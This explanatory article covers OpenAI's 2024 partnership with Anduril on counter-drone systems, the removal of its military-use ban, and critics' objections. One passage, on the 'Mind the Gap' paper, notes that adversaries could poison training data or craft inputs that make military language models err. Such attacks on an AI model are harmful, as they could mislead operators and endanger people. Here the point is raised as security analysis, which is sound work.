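# OpenAI's December 2024 partnership with Anduril and its turn to defense work

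## The end of OpenAI's ban on military use and the deal with Anduril

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril Industries, an American weapons maker, announced a partnership to improve defenses against military drones. OpenAI would contribute its AI models, and Anduril its equipment, software and data on drone attacks. Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules had barred customers from using its models for "military and warfare" purposes. According to Somerville and Seetharaman's *OpenAI enters Silicon Valley's hot new biz* (2024), the deal was OpenAI's deepest involvement so far with the US Department of Defense and its first with a commercial weapons maker.

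OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that its founders meant to put safeguards ahead of speed, according to Axios's *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*. It is best known for its large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. By late 2024 the company was valued at more than $150 billion and was becoming a more conventional for-profit business, a change it completed in 2025. Its stated mission, as worded in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity.

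Palmer Luckey, who had earlier founded the virtual-reality firm Oculus, co-founded Anduril as a defense company in 2017. It builds drones and command-and-control systems, and an AFP report on SpaceDaily lists the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom among its customers. Its Lattice software merges data from sensors and lets operators direct drones and weapons. By the time of the OpenAI deal, Anduril also supplied Replicator, a program the Pentagon created to get around its own slow purchasing. According to Military Times' *Anduril, OpenAI join to boost counter-drone tech for US bases, troops* (2024), the Pentagon expected Replicator's first phase to field thousands of small drones by the summer of 2025 and was using the next phase to bring counter-drone technology to the armed services.

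### The rewrite of January 2024

OpenAI's usage policies are its published rules on what customers may do with its models. A customer who breaks them can lose access. Through 2023 the rules were a list of disallowed uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) includes headings for illegal activity, malware, "high risk government decision-making" and "activity that has high risk of physical harm," and gives "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples under the last of these.

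On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced the list. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms of service. OpenAI had sorted its prohibitions into three lists, and the "universal" one took in the older restrictions in new words, with added examples. The company has revised the policies three more times. The revision of January 2025 concerned prohibitions under applicable laws. The two later texts, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), changed the rules on weapons and on work for governments:

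| Version | Weapons | Military and national security work |
|---|---|---|
| Until 10 January 2024 | "weapons development" banned, as a high risk of physical harm | "military and warfare" banned, as a high risk of physical harm |
| From 10 January 2024 | "develop or use weapons" banned, as an example of harming others | Ban on "military and warfare" removed |
| From 29 October 2025 | "weapons development, procurement, or use" banned, conventional weapons included | National security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval |
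| From 20 November 2026 | Same wording as in October 2025 | Same, with law enforcement added; OpenAI may grant case-by-case exceptions to its rules |

The January 2024 rule was broader on weapons than the previous one because it covered using them as well as developing them. OpenAI also listed further examples of harm: injuring others, destroying property, and unauthorized activity that breaches the security of a service or system. But it removed the general ban on use by armed forces without replacing it. An army office could now use ChatGPT to process purchase orders or write routine code, which the old rule had prohibited. The tone also changed. The Independent noted a new line in which OpenAI told customers they should have the "flexibility to use our services as you see fit."

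OpenAI did not announce that it had deleted the phrase. Its changelog entry for that day, still on the policies page, describes an update to make the rules "clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." The public learned of the deletion two days later, on 12 January, from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. Several outside experts in the article interpreted the change as a weakening of the company's stance.

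Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first told the site that the rewrite was meant to improve readability. Felix said the company wanted universal principles that people could remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others", now that ordinary users were building their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but said that everyone, including the military, was still barred from developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property and breaching systems.

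In a later email, Felix gave another reason, which was that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain national security uses that fit its mission, such as a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes 'Military and Warfare' Usage Ban Wording* includes a fuller statement that OpenAI gave to the technology site Engadget. In it, OpenAI described the DARPA work as a way to secure the open-source software that industry and critical infrastructure depend on. OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the word "military" in its old policies allowed such work.

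Readability is a fair explanation for why OpenAI shortened and regrouped its rules, but the DARPA explanation also accounts for why it kept one example under the old heading and dropped the one beside it. OpenAI told Engadget that it was "already working" with the agency. If so, the collaboration very probably began while the ban was still in force, under rules that OpenAI itself thought might forbid it. The company cited its DARPA work again in its October 2024 statement on national security.

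### The rules since October 2025

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 policy contains the word "military." OpenAI has replaced the old ban with a requirement that customers get the company's "review and approval" before using its models for national security or intelligence purposes. The 2025 policy also prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including national security, without human review. In the 2026 policy, OpenAI extended that rule from decisions to "actions," which it defined as steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services.

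The larger addition of 2026 is a section on approved uses. OpenAI may exempt a particular partner from "certain restrictions" if it judges the use beneficial and the safeguards adequate. The exemption covers only that partner and that use, under the agreed conditions. The section gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as its example. OpenAI does not list which restrictions it can lift, so the wording does not rule out an exemption from the weapons clause.

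OpenAI says it will apply a set of principles that it published on 8 July 2026 with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). In them, it refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including decisions to use force) without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It also states that the principles "do not categorically exclude" intelligence or military operations, whether offensive or defensive. A customer who read only the usage policies, which flatly prohibit weapons, would not learn that the principles allow OpenAI to approve work on targeting after closer scrutiny.

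### The route through Microsoft

Even before 2024, the ban prevented less military use than its wording suggested. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and a major defense contractor, resells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. In June 2023, it opened that offering to the Pentagon and other customers of Azure Government, its separate cloud for American government agencies.

Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* explains that the models stayed in the company's commercial data centers. An agency's application ran in the government cloud and exchanged queries and replies with the models over Microsoft's encrypted network. Microsoft promised not to train the models on the agency's data. Customers had to register and be approved to use the service. Microsoft suggested that agencies use it to summarize field reports, search their own records and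 generate code.

The Pentagon's Defense Technical Information Center, which gathers and shares military research, took up the offer at once. An official there confirmed that the center would experiment with the models, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). OpenAI's ban on military use remained in place for another seven months.

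The episode drew little notice until March 2026, when WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had tested OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays the report and Microsoft's reply. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and said it was subject to Microsoft's terms of service, but did not say when the Pentagon gained access. The anonymous sourcing matters less because the research center had confirmed its plans on the record three years earlier. Neither Bloomberg nor Gizmodo gives the scale or purpose of the tests.

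Whether the tests broke OpenAI's rules depends on whether those rules covered customers who used its models through Microsoft. OpenAI had written its 2023 policies for "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services," which would seem to include someone querying GPT-4 through Azure. But the customer's contract was with Microsoft, which says its own terms governed. According to The Intercept, OpenAI would not say during 2023 whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon at all. When the site looked through the custom chatbots on OpenAI's own platform in January 2024, it found signs that military personnel were already using them for paperwork.

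Defense agencies gained more access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud after the ban ended. In August 2024, Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir partnered to offer AI services to defense and intelligence agencies on classified networks, the separate, secured systems that hold secret information. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported that GPT-4 was central to the arrangement. OpenAI's models therefore had a path to classified networks through Microsoft before OpenAI announced its deal with Anduril. By April 2025, Azure OpenAI Service was authorized for every classification level of U.S. government data, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025).

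### What OpenAI and Anduril announced

Earlier in 2024, before its December partnership with Anduril, OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board and hired Sasha Baker, a former Pentagon official, to build a team for national security policy. In November, the rival AI company Anthropic agreed to supply its models to American defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business.

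Anduril announced the partnership in a press release, which ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* reprints in full. The two companies would work on counter-drone systems, the equipment and software that detect, identify, track and stop hostile drones. Anduril wrote that the companies aimed to improve these systems' ability to "detect, assess and respond to" potentially lethal threats from the air in real time.

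OpenAI's models had a narrower role. According to the release, the companies would "explore" how the models could combine urgent data quickly, reduce the load on human operators and give them a better picture of what was happening around them. An Anduril spokesperson described much the same role in Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, saying that OpenAI's tools, added to Lattice, would help operators assess drone threats faster and more accurately and make better decisions. In both descriptions the models would interpret information for people, and neither included a model choosing to fire.

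The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and military operations against them. The deal therefore went further than selling access to a finished product.

The companies said the improved systems would defend American and allied military personnel against attacks by "unmanned drones and other aerial devices." Armed groups and armies had used drones against American and allied forces in the Middle East and Ukraine, and in June 2024 the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that attacks by Iran-backed groups on ships in the Red Sea had affected 65 countries and 29 major energy and shipping firms. The release also included "legacy manned platforms," meaning older crewed aircraft, in its description of aerial threats.

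Anduril then placed the project within the race between the United States and China to lead in AI, which it said made this "a pivotal moment." If the United States ceded ground, Anduril argued, it risked losing the technological advantage on which its security had rested for decades. The company warned of adversaries who did not share a commitment to freedom and democracy and who would use AI to threaten other countries. It said the partnership was meant to ensure that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had the most advanced, effective and safe AI available anywhere, a much broader aim than shooting down drones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, kept closer to the immediate task, saying that the deal would help protect American military personnel and help the national security community "understand and responsibly use this technology."

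The companies disclosed no financial terms, named no bases or regions where the system would operate, and gave no dates for development or delivery. The release mentions GPT-4o and o1, two of OpenAI's leading models at the time, only in describing OpenAI's products, and does not identify the models Anduril would use. Anduril promised "robust oversight" and protocols for trust and accountability, but did not say who would provide the oversight or what the protocols contained. Defense One suggested that the deal might be connected to a new $100 million Pentagon contract under which Anduril would combine data from the battlefield and elsewhere, but this was the outlet's inference, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its questions.

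### The limits OpenAI stated

The press release contains purposes and no prohibitions. The limits on the work came from other statements, to reporters and to OpenAI's own employees:

- The work was solely on defensive systems. Executives gave employees this assurance after the announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which relied on internal messages that the Washington Post had reviewed.
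- OpenAI's technology would go into Anduril's counter-drone software and would not be part of Anduril's other weapons systems. Somerville and Seetharaman reported this as a term of the agreement, and added that OpenAI still prohibited the use of its models in offensive weapons.
- The systems were there to protect US and allied military personnel. This is the purpose given in the release, and Altman repeated the American half of it.
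- The partnership complied with the usage policies and would not produce anything designed to harm others. OpenAI's statement to this effect appears in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Strikes Deal With Military Contractor to Provide AI for Attack Drones*, whose headline describes a different product from the one the companies announced.

In practice, OpenAI was also limited to unclassified work, although the announcement does not mention classification. OpenAI did not announce its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks until February 2026. Before then, according to Gizmodo, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared to operate on them.

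## The case for defense work and its fit with OpenAI's mission

OpenAI published its case for national security work about six weeks before it announced the Anduril deal. On 24 October 2024, the Biden administration released the first presidential memorandum on AI and national security. It encouraged agencies to adopt AI systems to keep an edge over foreign adversaries and stressed that they should do so safely, according to The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*. OpenAI responded the same day with a statement, "OpenAI's approach to AI and national security," that described work for the United States and its allies as a way to carry out its mission.

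### The argument from mission

The statement is short and informal, but its reasoning fits into three steps:

1. AI can strengthen democratic values or undermine them. Its benefits will reach people broadly only if democracies lead its development.
2. Democracies need capable AI, with safeguards, to protect people, deter adversaries and prevent conflict.
3. Helping the United States and its allies advance AI therefore serves OpenAI's mission.

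OpenAI put the conclusion strongly. It called such help "essential" to the mission, when it could have claimed only that the mission allowed it.

The first step in the argument came from Sam Altman's July 2024 op-ed in the Washington Post, *Who will control the future of AI?*, which described two possible worlds. In one, the United States and its allies spread the technology's benefits and open up access to it, and in the other, authoritarian states or movements use AI to "cement and expand their power." Altman wrote that there was "no third option" and that the American lead was far from guaranteed. According to Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024), he then listed steps that governments and companies should take for the democratic version to prevail.

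In October, OpenAI also said that, to choose its projects, its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use against its usage policies and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. These values are broad enough that two reasonable reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same contract. OpenAI's examples make its intentions clearer. It cited its cybersecurity work with DARPA, the US Agency for International Development's use of ChatGPT to cut paperwork, and a bioscience research partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It also suggested future uses such as scientific research, logistics, translation, summarizing documents, and studying and reducing civilian harm.

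None of these involves equipment that brings down aircraft. The general argument applies to the Anduril deal, since a counter-drone system protects people, but a reader of the October statement would not have expected OpenAI's next partner to be a weapons maker.

### What executives and supporters added

When employees questioned the deal on internal forums, executives replied that democratically elected governments needed access to advanced technology and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless, according to The Decoder. On this view, OpenAI's restraint would not hinder those states and would leave American forces with worse tools. Altman said the company was proud to help protect "the people who risk their lives" for the country.

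The counter-drone deal fits the case for defense work unusually well. Its stated purpose is to protect people under attack, and that benefit does not depend on winning a long contest with China. Someone who doubts most of what OpenAI claims about democracy and AI could still want a base's defenders to identify an incoming drone sooner.

When announcing the deal, Altman also argued that it would help officials understand AI. Katrina Mulligan, who joined OpenAI in 2024 after working with the US Army and on President Obama's National Security Council, made the same point at a defense conference in 2025. She said that part of developing AI safely "means we have to partner with government" (The Washington Times, 2025). In its July 2026 principles, OpenAI added that such work should help agencies identify tasks for which AI is not yet reliable enough.

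Officials probably learn a model's weaknesses faster by working with its makers. But OpenAI already had DARPA, Los Alamos and other agencies to work with, so this point supports cooperation with government in general much more than this contract. A supplier also has an obvious interest in giving its customers a favorable view of its product.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defended the partnership in a December 2024 Washington Post op-ed, which CSET lists as *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024). In GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here*, she had already described "a lot of both interest and pressure" on the national security community to test generative AI. If she was right about the demand, the military was going to acquire such models anyway, and the open questions were who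 would supply them and how well it would work with them.

Despite her support, Probasco also saw drawbacks to the military's use of AI. In an August 2026 Foreign Affairs piece, which her center, CSET, lists as *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), she examined how the military's growing use of AI might affect decision-making and human judgment.

Some OpenAI employees also approved of the Anduril deal, according to The Decoder, although nobody has published a count of either side. An employee who spoke to CNN in 2026, in a report carried by KQ2, said many colleagues recognized the need to support the government as it competed with China, but felt the company had rushed a later, larger Pentagon contract.

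### Replies to the premises

Altman's choice between two worlds leaves out several others. Rival states might agree to limit some military uses of AI, or democracies might lead in AI and then misuse it against their own citizens. OpenAI has since acknowledged the second danger, writing in the 2026 principles that giving powerful AI to "any government" risks concentrating power and threatens checks and balances. It still concluded that democracies need the technology, but now wanted its partnerships to strengthen the courts, lawmakers and auditors who oversee the agencies using it. This argument is better than the 2024 one because OpenAI no longer treats an elected government as a sufficient safeguard.

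The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had once discussed, and then dropped, a plan to pit world leaders against each other. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* relays the account. The abandoned plan is weak evidence about what executives believed in 2024, but it suggests that OpenAI came to support democratic leadership over time.

The second premise, that democracies need capable AI for their defense, is easier to accept, but it does not establish that they need it from OpenAI. Anduril already had a working counter-drone system, and in November 2024 it announced a $200 million contract to supply it to the Marine Corps. Meta also said that month that it would make its models available to defense companies, including Anduril. The Pentagon would therefore not have gone without language models if OpenAI had declined. Supporters can rightly reply that a refusal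 would have achieved nothing. But a company that calls its help essential needs to show that its contribution makes a difference, and OpenAI and Anduril had promised only to explore what the models could do.

Some employees answered the executives by pointing out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. If so, improving the equipment of "U.S. and allied" forces is not the same as arming democracies. Anduril sells to militaries around the world, and the companies did not specify in their announcement which allies they meant.

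OpenAI had no public answer to this in 2024 but gave one in its 2026 principles. It conceded there that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework." For those countries, OpenAI said, strategic alignment may matter but should not settle the question alone, and it would also consider human rights, the strength of the law and oversight of the particular use. OpenAI thus accepted the employees' factual point and replaced a simple rule with case-by-case judgment. The United States still has a special position under this approach, as OpenAI's home jurisdiction and the government it expects to work with most.

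### What the Charter says about military work

The OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of its mission and principles, does not forbid military work or mention armed forces, weapons or war. But three of its commitments bear on whether defense work fits the mission.

The most relevant commitment in OpenAI's Charter is a promise not to enable uses of AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power." The promise therefore applies to today's models as well as future ones. Harming humanity is a much higher bar than harming a person, and software that helps soldiers spot hostile drones does not come near it. The clause about power is harder to satisfy. A single defensive system hardly shifts the balance of power, but a general policy of giving one country's military and intelligence agencies the best AI available might. Whether such a policy would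 break the promise depends on the meaning of "unduly," which the Charter does not define. In April 2026, Altman renewed the pledge in *Our principles*, promising to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few," though his main worry there was a small group of companies controlling superintelligence.

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Its argument for defense work has to connect that duty to the interests of one alliance, and the claim about democratic leadership is meant to do that. Without that claim, the rest of the argument has little to do with the mission.

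In its third commitment, OpenAI said it was worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The promise covers competition between AI developers, not between militaries, so the Anduril deal did not break it. But the deal is in some tension with its spirit, because OpenAI treated a race as a danger to defuse in 2018 and by 2024 was joining a partner that cited the race with China as a reason to act.

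MIT Technology Review has stated that OpenAI had vowed that defense work would contradict its mission, but the record supports a weaker claim. OpenAI did ban military use until January 2024, classing it as having a high risk of physical harm, but neither the Charter nor the old usage policies contain a vow about the mission. Anna Makanju, then the company's vice president of global affairs, told an interviewer at Davos that the old rule was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military," as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. She added that many people thought it ruled out uses that matched what OpenAI wanted to see in the world.

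Altman had left room for defense work as early as 2016. LittleSis' *Chris Lynch and Sam Altman have/had a professional relationship* reproduces a New Yorker passage from that year in which he said there were "some things we will never do with the Department of Defense," without listing them. He added that he felt conflicted because the department had the world's best cyber command. His promise of limits implied that other kinds of work were acceptable. Although OpenAI reversed a rule in 2024, it had not previously rejected military work as a matter of mission.

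### Money, competitors and the deal OpenAI refused

Critics explain the change more simply, saying that OpenAI needed the money. It reportedly expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024. The Wall Street Journal's article on the deal, reproduced in MindBlog's *The Future of Warfare* (2024), described defense as another source of revenue for a company with exorbitant computing costs. Jacobin's *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?* (2025) more bluntly presents military contracts as a way to cover the losses, and the hiring of more than a dozen former national security officials as preparation for winning those contracts.

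OpenAI was looking for sales. Before the Anduril deal, it had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy technology quickly, to try to win Pentagon work. In October 2024 it hired Palantir's former security chief to run its information security. It had also moved far from how it first described itself. In filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In its 2018 Charter, it already expected to need "substantial resources," and it promised to minimize conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit.

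However, the Pentagon contracts available in 2024 were small compared with OpenAI's losses. Fortune reported that October that the Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI work, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. The largest would have covered little more than 1 percent of a $5 billion loss. Immediate revenue is therefore a weak explanation for the Anduril deal. A better one is that OpenAI wanted to establish itself early in a market that would grow. The hiring fits that motive, but a company that sincerely wanted to do careful national security work would also need people who knew the field.

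Competition may have affected the timing of the partnership. In early November 2024, Meta opened its models to American agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen, and Anthropic announced its agreement with Palantir and Amazon days later. Sherwood News' *OpenAI strikes deal with Anduril to bring its AI to the battlefield* describes AI companies "tripping over each other" to enter defense once the Biden administration had approved of it. But OpenAI had lifted its ban ten months before these announcements, so they cannot have caused the original policy change.

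The Journal also suggested a political benefit. Palmer Luckey was an early supporter of Donald Trump and close to Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. An alliance with Luckey's company might soften any attack from Musk under the new administration. Altman said on the day of the announcement that he did not expect Musk to use political power against competitors. No evidence has emerged that this possible benefit shaped the deal.

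OpenAI's refusal of an offer from Palantir is the best evidence against a purely commercial account of its turn to defense work. According to WIRED, Palantir approached OpenAI in autumn 2024 about joining FedStart, a program that helps software firms sell to the government by running their products on Palantir's already approved systems. OpenAI declined and told employees that the arrangement was too risky. A company that wanted any defense revenue it could get would probably have accepted.

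OpenAI gave up less than it might seem by refusing a direct role in Palantir's FedStart program. Under an August partnership with Palantir, Microsoft was already offering OpenAI's models to the same market alongside Palantir's products, which included targeting tools (Fortune, 2024). The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI was choosing among military projects, but "too risky" could mean risky for the company's reputation as easily as for the people its technology might affect.

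## The objections of employees and outside researchers

OpenAI employees began questioning the Anduril deal on internal forums on 4 December 2024, the day the companies announced it. Several outside researchers had raised related objections in January 2024, when OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. They were criticizing the policy change, but some of their arguments also fit the Anduril deal closely.

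### The staff discussion

OpenAI employees asked the company for more transparency about the deal, according to internal messages that the Washington Post reviewed and The Decoder described. They doubted that OpenAI could confine its models to defense against drones, and they asked how it would prevent their use against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker. Another feared for OpenAI's reputation, while some colleagues defended the deal.

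Executives quickly replied that the work involved only defensive systems. This explained the work's purpose but did not answer the employees' question about what would prevent other uses.

The discussion seems to have been small. WIRED reported in 2026 that a few dozen employees had joined a Slack channel to talk about their concerns. Channel membership is at best a rough measure of opposition, since people also join to read or to argue the other side, and some who objected may have kept quiet. Some staff had also disliked the January rewrite, but nobody protested openly, according to Futurism's *Lethal Tech*, which drew on WIRED's sources.

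No resignation over the Anduril deal is publicly known. Many people left OpenAI during 2024, and Lazzaro (2024) wrote in Fortune, seven weeks before the announcement, that there was no way to tell whether the company's military ambitions had played a part. Some of those leaving cited safety, but most gave only generic reasons, such as new opportunities.

Google had faced a much larger protest in 2018, when thousands of its employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google stepped away from the contract. Defense One presented OpenAI's deal as a sign of how far Silicon Valley's attitude had changed since then. Google was a far bigger company, so comparing the number of protesters exaggerates the difference, and protecting soldiers from drones is easier to defend than helping to find people on the ground. Still, unlike the Google protest, the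 discussion at OpenAI did not end the work. AI workers were still interested in the subject in 2026, when almost a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

### Keeping defense separate from attack

Whether OpenAI could limit its models to drone defense depends partly on how counter-drone systems work. In late November 2024, a reporter for MIT Technology Review watched Anduril demonstrate one at a weapons test site in California and described it in *We saw a demo of the new AI system* (2024). The scenario was a drone threatening an American or allied base, the problem OpenAI had agreed to work on.

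The exercise began with a truck driving toward the base. A Sentry tower, which carries cameras and other sensors, identified it as a possible threat and marked it as a dot on a screen. Lattice then displayed a message with an option to send a surveillance drone. The operator clicked, and the drone flew itself to the truck using the tower's location data. When the truck passed behind some hills and the tower's camera lost it, the drone kept the truck's position on the screen.

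Then someone got out of the truck and launched a drone. Lattice labeled the drone a threat as well and offered the operator an attack drone, which flew out and locked onto the first one. One more click would have crashed the attack drone into its target, but Anduril stopped there because it isn't allowed to bring down drones at that site. One person with a mouse and a computer could have run the whole operation.

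The companies did not say in their announcement where OpenAI's models would fit into this sequence. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that OpenAI's technology promised to turn large volumes of data into something that operators and analysts could use. On that description, a language model would most plausibly help between detection and the operator's decision:

| Step | What a language model could do | Use beyond drone defense |
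|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect an object | Little, since other software processes images and radar signals | The tower that spots a drone also spots trucks, and could spot a piloted aircraft |
| Lattice identifies a threat | Combine sensor data with written reports, compare the object with past attacks, explain the alert | Works for any kind of target on which the model has enough data |
| An operator decides what to do | Summarize the situation, answer questions, set out options | Helps equally with choosing a target to attack |
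| An interceptor stops the drone | Nothing, in the role the companies described | Depends on the hardware, since a device that can ram a small drone may not stop a jet |

The steps where a language model would be most useful are also the easiest to apply to other missions. In Anduril's demonstration, the system tracked a truck carrying at least one person before any hostile drone appeared.

Anduril was also extending Lattice well beyond drone defense. On 6 December, two days after the OpenAI announcement, Anduril and Palantir said the military would be able to use Lattice together with Maven, the program that Google's employees had protested and that Palantir now operated. They also planned to compile data collected in Lattice, including classified information, to train AI models. MIT Technology Review expected this larger collection to help Anduril build models with OpenAI. On 10 December,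 Anduril expanded Lattice Mesh, which lets other manufacturers' equipment share data through its software. More than ten companies were already connecting hardware, including autonomous submarines and self-driving trucks.

The agreement reportedly limited OpenAI's technology to Anduril's counter-drone software, which gave OpenAI an answer to this objection. The limit is technically feasible, because Anduril could run the model inside one application and block the rest of Lattice from using it. An Anduril spokesperson also said that Mesh does not recommend battlefield decisions and only brings urgent information to the people making them. The employees were right that the technology could be used beyond counter-drone work, but this does not show that Anduril would use it that way. However, the limit lasts only as long as both companies want to keep it, and outsiders cannot verify it.

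The question about crewed aircraft was harder for executives to answer because, as Verdict also reported, the companies had listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats. The companies may have mentioned these only as background. But shooting down a piloted aircraft that is attacking a base is also defensive, so executives could have helped to kill a pilot without breaking their promise to do purely defensive work.

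### Weapons and OpenAI's own rule

When OpenAI announced the deal, its usage policies still did not allow customers to "develop or use weapons." Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had already told The Intercept in January that the policies' new wording seemed to leave room for supporting military operations, as long as OpenAI avoided weapons development in a narrow sense. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting systems on those terms, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control.

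Suchman's argument, made eleven months before the Anduril deal, applies directly to it because Lattice is command-and-control software. In the California demonstration, the attack drone flew at its target because an operator responded to an alert, and OpenAI proposed to give operators better information at that moment.

Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems who then worked at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the old policy clearly excluded military activity, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. She argued that because much weapons development and warfare is lawful, the change could have serious consequences for safety.

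OpenAI replied that the partnership would produce nothing designed to harm others, and there is a reasonable argument for this. The January policy gave weapons as an example of harming people, so a system that only destroys unmanned drones might fall outside the rule's purpose. But the policy also listed destroying property, and a system that rams drones is designed to do that. The argument fails altogether if the target has a pilot.

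On a plain reading, the critics were right about the rule. OpenAI could have written an exception for defensive systems in 2024 and defended it openly, but it did not add a procedure for exempting approved partners until November 2026.

Suchman's argument can also be taken too far. The Intercept suggested that even harmless office work for a military assists an institution whose main purpose is lethality. That standard makes a payroll program objectionable and doesn't distinguish it from software that helps someone intercept a drone. Suchman's own version is more useful because she singled out the systems through which people direct weapons.

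### Reliability in combat

Khlaaf also argued that language models are too inaccurate for war. They can reproduce biases in their training data, and they sometimes hallucinate, or present invented information as fact. She told The Intercept that in military use these faults could only make operations less precise and lead to more civilian casualties. Some Pentagon leaders had similar doubts. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in November 2023 that most available AI products were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles.

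Khlaaf argued that OpenAI knew the dangers, citing research she had done with its staff. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) studied Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code. They tested what it could do, then listed ways it might cause harm and rated each by severity and likelihood. One hazard was that governments or other groups might use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems more easily. They rated this "catastrophic", a category that includes deaths, but "improbable", because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. They considered the risk acceptable if managers reviewed it, but warned that it might grow as the model advanced.

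This is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers had thought about weapons well before 2024, but weak evidence that language models fail in combat, because the weapons hazard came from a model becoming more capable. In the same paper, Khlaaf and her co-authors described a hazard closer to the Anduril case. They warned that programmers who trusted Codex too much would miss safety problems they would have caught by hand, and called this "falling asleep at the wheel." An operator who relies on a model to interpret alerts could make the same mistake.

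Two months before the deal, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) also raised a security objection. Engineers normally record every part and process that goes into a military system so that they can detect tampering. Nobody can keep such a record for a commercial language model, because it learns from enormous quantities of web text and from the ratings of many workers. An adversary could plant misleading material in the training data, or find inputs that cause the finished model to make errors.

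Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that it might be impossible to secure such models to the standard that military deployment requires. They argued that further training for military tasks, which OpenAI and Anduril were planning, would not solve the problem because attackers could bypass it. They also cited the Navy's chief information officer, who had advised against commercial models for operational use. They worried most that models trained on personal data could help people conduct surveillance and choose targets. This concern has little bearing on identifying drones but matters a great deal for intelligence work.

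By March 2026, Khlaaf was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. She repeated her case in *Key Questions on the Role of Technology* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026), a collection of expert comments on the war in Iran. She said generative AI was often only 50 percent accurate and was unlikely to cope with situations unlike its training data. She also called the difference between AI that advises a person and AI that controls a weapon superficial, because people tend to accept what a computer suggests (automation bias).

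Khlaaf did not tie the 50 percent figure to a particular model or task. Accuracy varies greatly with both, so the figure is weak evidence of how a model trained on Anduril's drone data would perform. Models have also become much better at unfamiliar problems since 2024, which weakens her argument about novelty. Her point about automation bias remains stronger because it concerns people. In Anduril's demonstration, a person made the decision with one click, and a confident but mistaken summary could easily influence that decision.

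In September 2026, CNN reported that the American military had nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of a false AI-generated intelligence report. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) recounts the incident without identifying the model. The incident supports Khlaaf's concern that an AI error can get past several people and come close to causing an attack. But one near miss cannot show how often such errors happen, or whether people working without AI would make fewer. Defending a base also differs from preparing an intelligence report, because an operator has much less time to check the model's work but can compare it with live pictures of the target.

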